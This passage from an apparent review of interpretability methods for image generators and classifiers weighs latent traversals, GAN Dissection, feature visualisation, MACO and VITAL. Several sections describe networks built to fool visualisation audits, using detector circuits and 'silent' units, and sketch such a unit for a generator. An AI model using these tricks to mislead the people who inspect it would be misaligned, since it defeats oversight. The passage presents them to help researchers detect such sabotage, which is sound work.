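The main objection to studying latent variables is that a traversal treats the decoder as a black box. It may show that a variable turns the walls from red to blue, but not which layers or channels do this, or whether the same channels also colour the floor. *GAN Dissection* at least identifies 20 units and shows that trees disappear without them. A latent code also describes the whole image, so a direction that adds doors may add them to every building. Bau and colleagues could instead switch on door units at a chosen position.

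Roy and colleagues object that the usual disentanglement scores treat the model as a black box, and they use patching and mediation to address this. In the β-VAE trained on dSprites, the first two convolutional layers of the encoder had mediation strengths of about 0.12 to 0.14 for object shape, while the third had only 0.001. The values were almost the same for size, orientation and position. They conclude that the convolutional layers extract features used for all factors, and that the factors separate only in the final step from these layers to the latent variables.

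This tells us about the encoder, but a traversal runs through the decoder. The tabular study also casts doubt on the measure. In its fully connected encoders, mediation was close to 1 for every layer, and patching gave nearly the same result at every layer. The researchers explain that each layer receives everything from the one before, so holding any whole layer fixed blocks the entire effect. They suggest that convolutional encoders avoid this problem, but the convolutional encoder in the earlier paper is also a simple chain of layers, so holding a whole layer fixed should block the entire effect there too. The earlier paper's low values probably come from a different way of computing mediation, and it's unclear what the drop at the third layer means.

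The framework paper's argument that all four levels are needed doesn't settle the matter either. The paper removed one level at a time. Removing the sweeps, the input changes or the mediation analysis eliminated at least one score, while removing patching eliminated none. The losses were inevitable because each lost score was defined by the intervention that was removed.

A researcher could answer the objection better by holding only part of a decoder layer fixed. The first layer of the framework's decoder has 128 parallel channels. The researcher could sweep the variable for wall colour while keeping one channel at its starting values. If the walls still change colour, that channel isn't necessary for the effect. Fixing larger sets would show how many channels it takes to stop the change. The reverse test would let only those channels change and hold the rest fixed. The decoder computes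 all the values used in these tests, so the researcher doesn't have to invent an activation for the unit, though the mixture of old and new values may still be unusual.

Beguš and Zhou followed a latent variable through every layer of their speech generator and saw where the hiss of [s] formed. They already knew the variable's effect, so they knew what to look for in the hidden channels.

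## Whether a picture of a unit can be trusted

Researchers usually visualise a unit because they don't know what it does, so they have nothing to check the picture against. Work on classifiers has shown that a clear picture may still be misleading, which raises the question of whether the method is worth transferring to VAEs and GANs. But some pictures are easier to check in a generator than in a classifier.

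### Networks built to fool the method

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They altered Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) to show that feature visualisation is unreliable in this sense.

Suppose the classifier has a unit F for feathers and a unit D for donuts. The researchers add a small detector E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced during visualisation. They then build a new unit

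A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is a large constant, say 100. If D is 5 and F is 20 for some photograph, then E is 1, the first term is 0 and A is 20, the same as F. During visualisation E is 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. The search therefore climbs the gradient of the donut unit and returns a donut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

The detector classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues used the circuit to give every unit in the last layer the picture of a different unit, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. By replacing the donut unit with a hard-coded filter, they could make the picture show the Mona Lisa.

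Their other method needs no detector. It adds a "silent" term to each unit, which is zero unless the activation exceeds the range produced by natural images. Feature visualisation usually pushes activations well above that range, so the silent term controls the search. In one layer of the classifier ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

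Few researchers will encounter a network sabotaged like this. The experiments mainly show that a unit's picture can fail to match its normal behaviour, though they also count against using feature visualisation to audit a network that somebody else trained.

### Ordinary networks

To see whether something similar happens without sabotage, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered Inception-V1 processes optimised images and photographs. They made ten visualisations of the output unit for each of ten classes. At every layer, they correlated the activations caused by these images with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that a score of 1 means the optimised images are as similar to the photographs as two photographs of the same class are to each other, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes.

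The scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion may be a little too strong. Photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which an optimised image should leave out, so some loss of similarity is intended. The test also covered only class units in one network. Still, the middle layers supposedly respond to object parts, and a good picture of "cat" should contain ears and paws. If the pictures were faithful, it is hard to see why the similarity scores would be so low in those layers.

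The paper also proves a limit on what we can infer from visualisation. At best, visualisation gives us the inputs at which a unit's activation f is highest and lowest, along with those two values. If we predict f(x) for some other image x by guessing the midpoint between the two values, we are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error. Two units may both peak at the same optimised image of a dog's head and reach their minimum at the same grey square, while one responds to all dogs and the other to almost nothing except that one image. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They guarantee an exact prediction only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

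This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces misleading units. They also found a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people scored higher on those whose search direction changed less over the first few steps (the rank correlation between change of angle and score was −0.36). The correlation was weaker when measured over the whole search, and another measure of straightness was unrelated to the scores.

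The theorem also applies to top-activating photographs, because a unit's strongest examples don't determine its response to other inputs. It is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

### What people can predict from the pictures

Experiments with people give a reason for caution about optimised images. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel of a classifier, either optimised with the 2017 recipe or chosen from natural photographs, and asked them which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised references, where chance was 50%. They did significantly better with natural references, and were also faster and more confident. With only one optimised image, accuracy fell to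 65%, again lower than with a single photograph.

The optimised images were informative, but less so than the simple alternative. The 82% figure probably overstates how informative they are, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range, and most images lie between those extremes.

Natural references may have had an unfair advantage, since participants could match them to the new photographs by colour or background. Optimised images should be better at showing which part of an image causes the activation, as with the lawn mower and the grass. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 by covering a different part of the same photograph in each of two copies and asking people which copy activated the unit more. They found no evidence that optimised images helped people understand the cause better than simpler alternatives did.

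### More natural pictures: MACO

One reply is that these experiments tested poor pictures, and that better ones would help. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that the 2017 recipe produces images with far more fine detail than photographs contain when the target is a modern vision transformer, but not when it is an older network such as VGG. The paper's method, MACO, fixes the wave strengths and optimises only the phases, so the search can't create speckle by strengthening the fine waves. MACO also applies random noise and cropping at each step.

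Fel and colleagues visualised 500 classes from each of three networks and tested the images on six other classifiers. Depending on the pair of networks, the classifiers recognised 48% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of those from the 2017 recipe. The FID improved much less, for example from 258 to 242 for one transformer, so the images were still very unlike photographs.

They also repeated the covered-photograph task with 174 participants. The odds of a right answer were about 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images, while images from the 2017 recipe made no significant difference. This is good evidence that MACO helps, but all the units were outputs for classes such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", where recognising the object is enough. Hidden units may be much harder. No group saw natural reference images, so we can't tell from this study whether MACO has closed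 the gap that Borowski found.

In a pilot for this study, people who saw no visualisations were already right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues moved the squares to make the main task harder.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that more natural pictures are not necessarily more faithful. A network may rely on a spurious pattern that is unusual in photographs, and showing it may require wave strengths that MACO doesn't allow.

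### Matching real images: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximising the activation with matching 50 reference images. For a class unit, these are random photographs of the class, and for a hidden unit, they are the photograph patches that activate it most. The method adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution, channel by channel, as those of the references.

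VITAL compares distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 9 at three positions of the new image, and the sorted reference values average 0, 2 and 4. The lowest value, 1, gets the target 0, the middle value, 5, gets 2, and the highest value, 9, gets 4. The loss is the average squared difference, here (9 + 1 + 25)/3, or about 11.7. This discourages repeated patterns, which would give the channel too many high values. The loss doesn't specify where the high values should be, which helps explain why VITAL has trouble with objects that have a complex spatial arrangement, such as an ambulance. For hidden units, VITAL also weights activations by their relevance to the target, so that grass behind a bird's beak counts for little.

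VITAL's measured gains are large. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified the class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For 90 hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also measured how often an optimised picture activated the unit more strongly than one of its 50 strongest photographs did. The score was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for the 2017 recipe, where 0.5 means no difference. MACO's pictures therefore usually activated hidden units less strongly than the best photographs did, which is a different failure from the extreme activations that silent units rely on.

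In a version of the covered-photograph task with 42 participants, people answered correctly for hidden units 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 recipe. The study reports no group without pictures. People in MACO's pilot reached 83% without any help, so it is difficult to say how much the pictures contributed to these scores.

VITAL also depends heavily on its references. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from other classes into the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but the network under study still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. Checking whether a network correctly classifies its own visualisations is therefore a weak test. For hidden units, the references are the unit's top-activating examples, so the picture is closer to a summary of what those examples have in common and can't serve as independent evidence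 about the unit.

This also makes it hard to apply the layer-by-layer check fairly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for every new method, but VITAL doesn't report it. Its pictures would probably score well, since its objective already makes the activations in several layers resemble those of real images.

### Whose contribution does the picture show?

MACO avoids learned image priors, such as the generator in DGN-AM, because Fel and colleagues argue that nobody can separate a generator's contribution to an image from that of the network under study. Suppose a classifier unit responds to a patch of orange fur, and the generator can produce such fur only as part of a fox. The search returns a fox, and the picture doesn't show whether the unit's response depends on the ears and tail. Nguyen and colleagues showed that a generator doesn't hide everything, since their pictures reproduced shuffled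 and blurred classes, but their result doesn't establish which details of a particular picture to believe.

The objection is weaker when the unit belongs to the generator, because no outside network adds anything to the picture and the model under study produces the fox itself. But we still don't know how much of the fox comes from the unit and how much from the rest of the generator. We can find out by changing the unit and generating the image again, which we can't do with a classifier.

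### What carries over to generators

None of these experiments involved a generator, so we can't infer from the low similarity scores or the human results how well a search over latent codes would work. The same underlying problem can still arise, because such a search can also find inputs that the network processes differently from normal ones.

Silent units would be easy to build in a generator. For example, a linear unit u·z with a code of 512 variables could be given the extra term 100 · max(0, w·z − 6), where w = 0.6u + 0.8v, v is perpendicular to u, and all three vectors have length 1. For random codes, w·z exceeds 6 about once in a billion times, so the extra term almost never affects the unit. A search over codes of typical length, about 22.6, first moves along u, which also raises w·z. Once w·z passes 6, the extra term dominates and pulls the code almost all the way to 22.6w. The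 final image then reflects v more than u, although the unit ordinarily doesn't depend on v.

Ranking a million random codes would almost certainly avoid this trap, since the chance that at least one of them triggers the added term is about 0.1%. Forcing the unit to a chosen value would also avoid it, because that bypasses the unit's inputs. These two checks are also the most useful ones on an unaltered generator.

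To compare an optimised code with ordinary samples, a researcher would first check whether the unit's activation lies within the range that random codes produce. The researcher could then repeat Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, replacing the photographs of a class with random codes that strongly activate the unit. The comparison should include the layers after the unit, because those layers produce the picture.

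Researchers can test whether the content in a unit's picture depends on that unit by changing the unit's activation directly. If the optimised image shows windows, windows should appear or grow in ordinary samples when the researcher raises the activation, and shrink when the researcher ablates the unit. Raising randomly chosen units by a similar amount would show how much change to expect from raising any unit. However, a unit that responds to churches at night but only brightens their windows would fail this test even if its optimised picture were accurate. Someone trying to deceive the researcher could also undermine the test by building a circuit that reacts to forced values.

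The published evidence for the four approaches has gone through these checks to very different degrees:

| Approach | Comparison with ordinary samples | Forcing the unit or variable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: LVO | Activations well above the normal range in the main case studies where the range is known | Steering didn't reproduce the diagonal strokes |
| Optimisation: Freund's VAE | Only indirectly, through a penalty based on the VAE's own loss | Decoded images resembled the optimised ones for all ten variables, if texture variables had random lower-layer samples |
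| Optimisation: codes for hidden units of a GAN or VAE decoder | No published test | No published test |
| Setting activations: Herdt and Maass | Vectors come from generated images, but filled layers are unusual | Built into the method, though for whole vectors and not single units |
| Labelling and switching: *GAN Dissection* | Labels come from ordinary samples | Measured on thousands of images, with random units as a control for artefact units |
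| Latent variables and directions | Single values stay in range, but combinations may not | Built into the method, though people usually name the effect by eye |

*GAN Dissection* has the best support because it needs no optimised input and uses a segmenter to measure whether the labelled object changes. Its weak point is that it forces units to take set values, particularly when many units change at once. Freund's experiments come closest to validating an optimised picture, but Freund set the variables to 10, far outside the usual range, and compared the images by eye. For LVO, the missing diagonal leaves the picture without independent support but doesn't refute it.

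The human studies also make it harder to justify a search over latent codes. Photographs were a better guide to a classifier's units than optimised images were, so top-activating samples may well be the better guide to a generator's units. Borowski's experiment would be easy to adapt to test this. One group would see optimised images for a generator's unit, and another would see its top-activating samples. Both groups would then choose which of two new samples activated the unit more, to measure whether they had learned what activates it. They would also choose which of two edited images resulted from raising the unit's activation, to measure whether they had learned how it affects the output.
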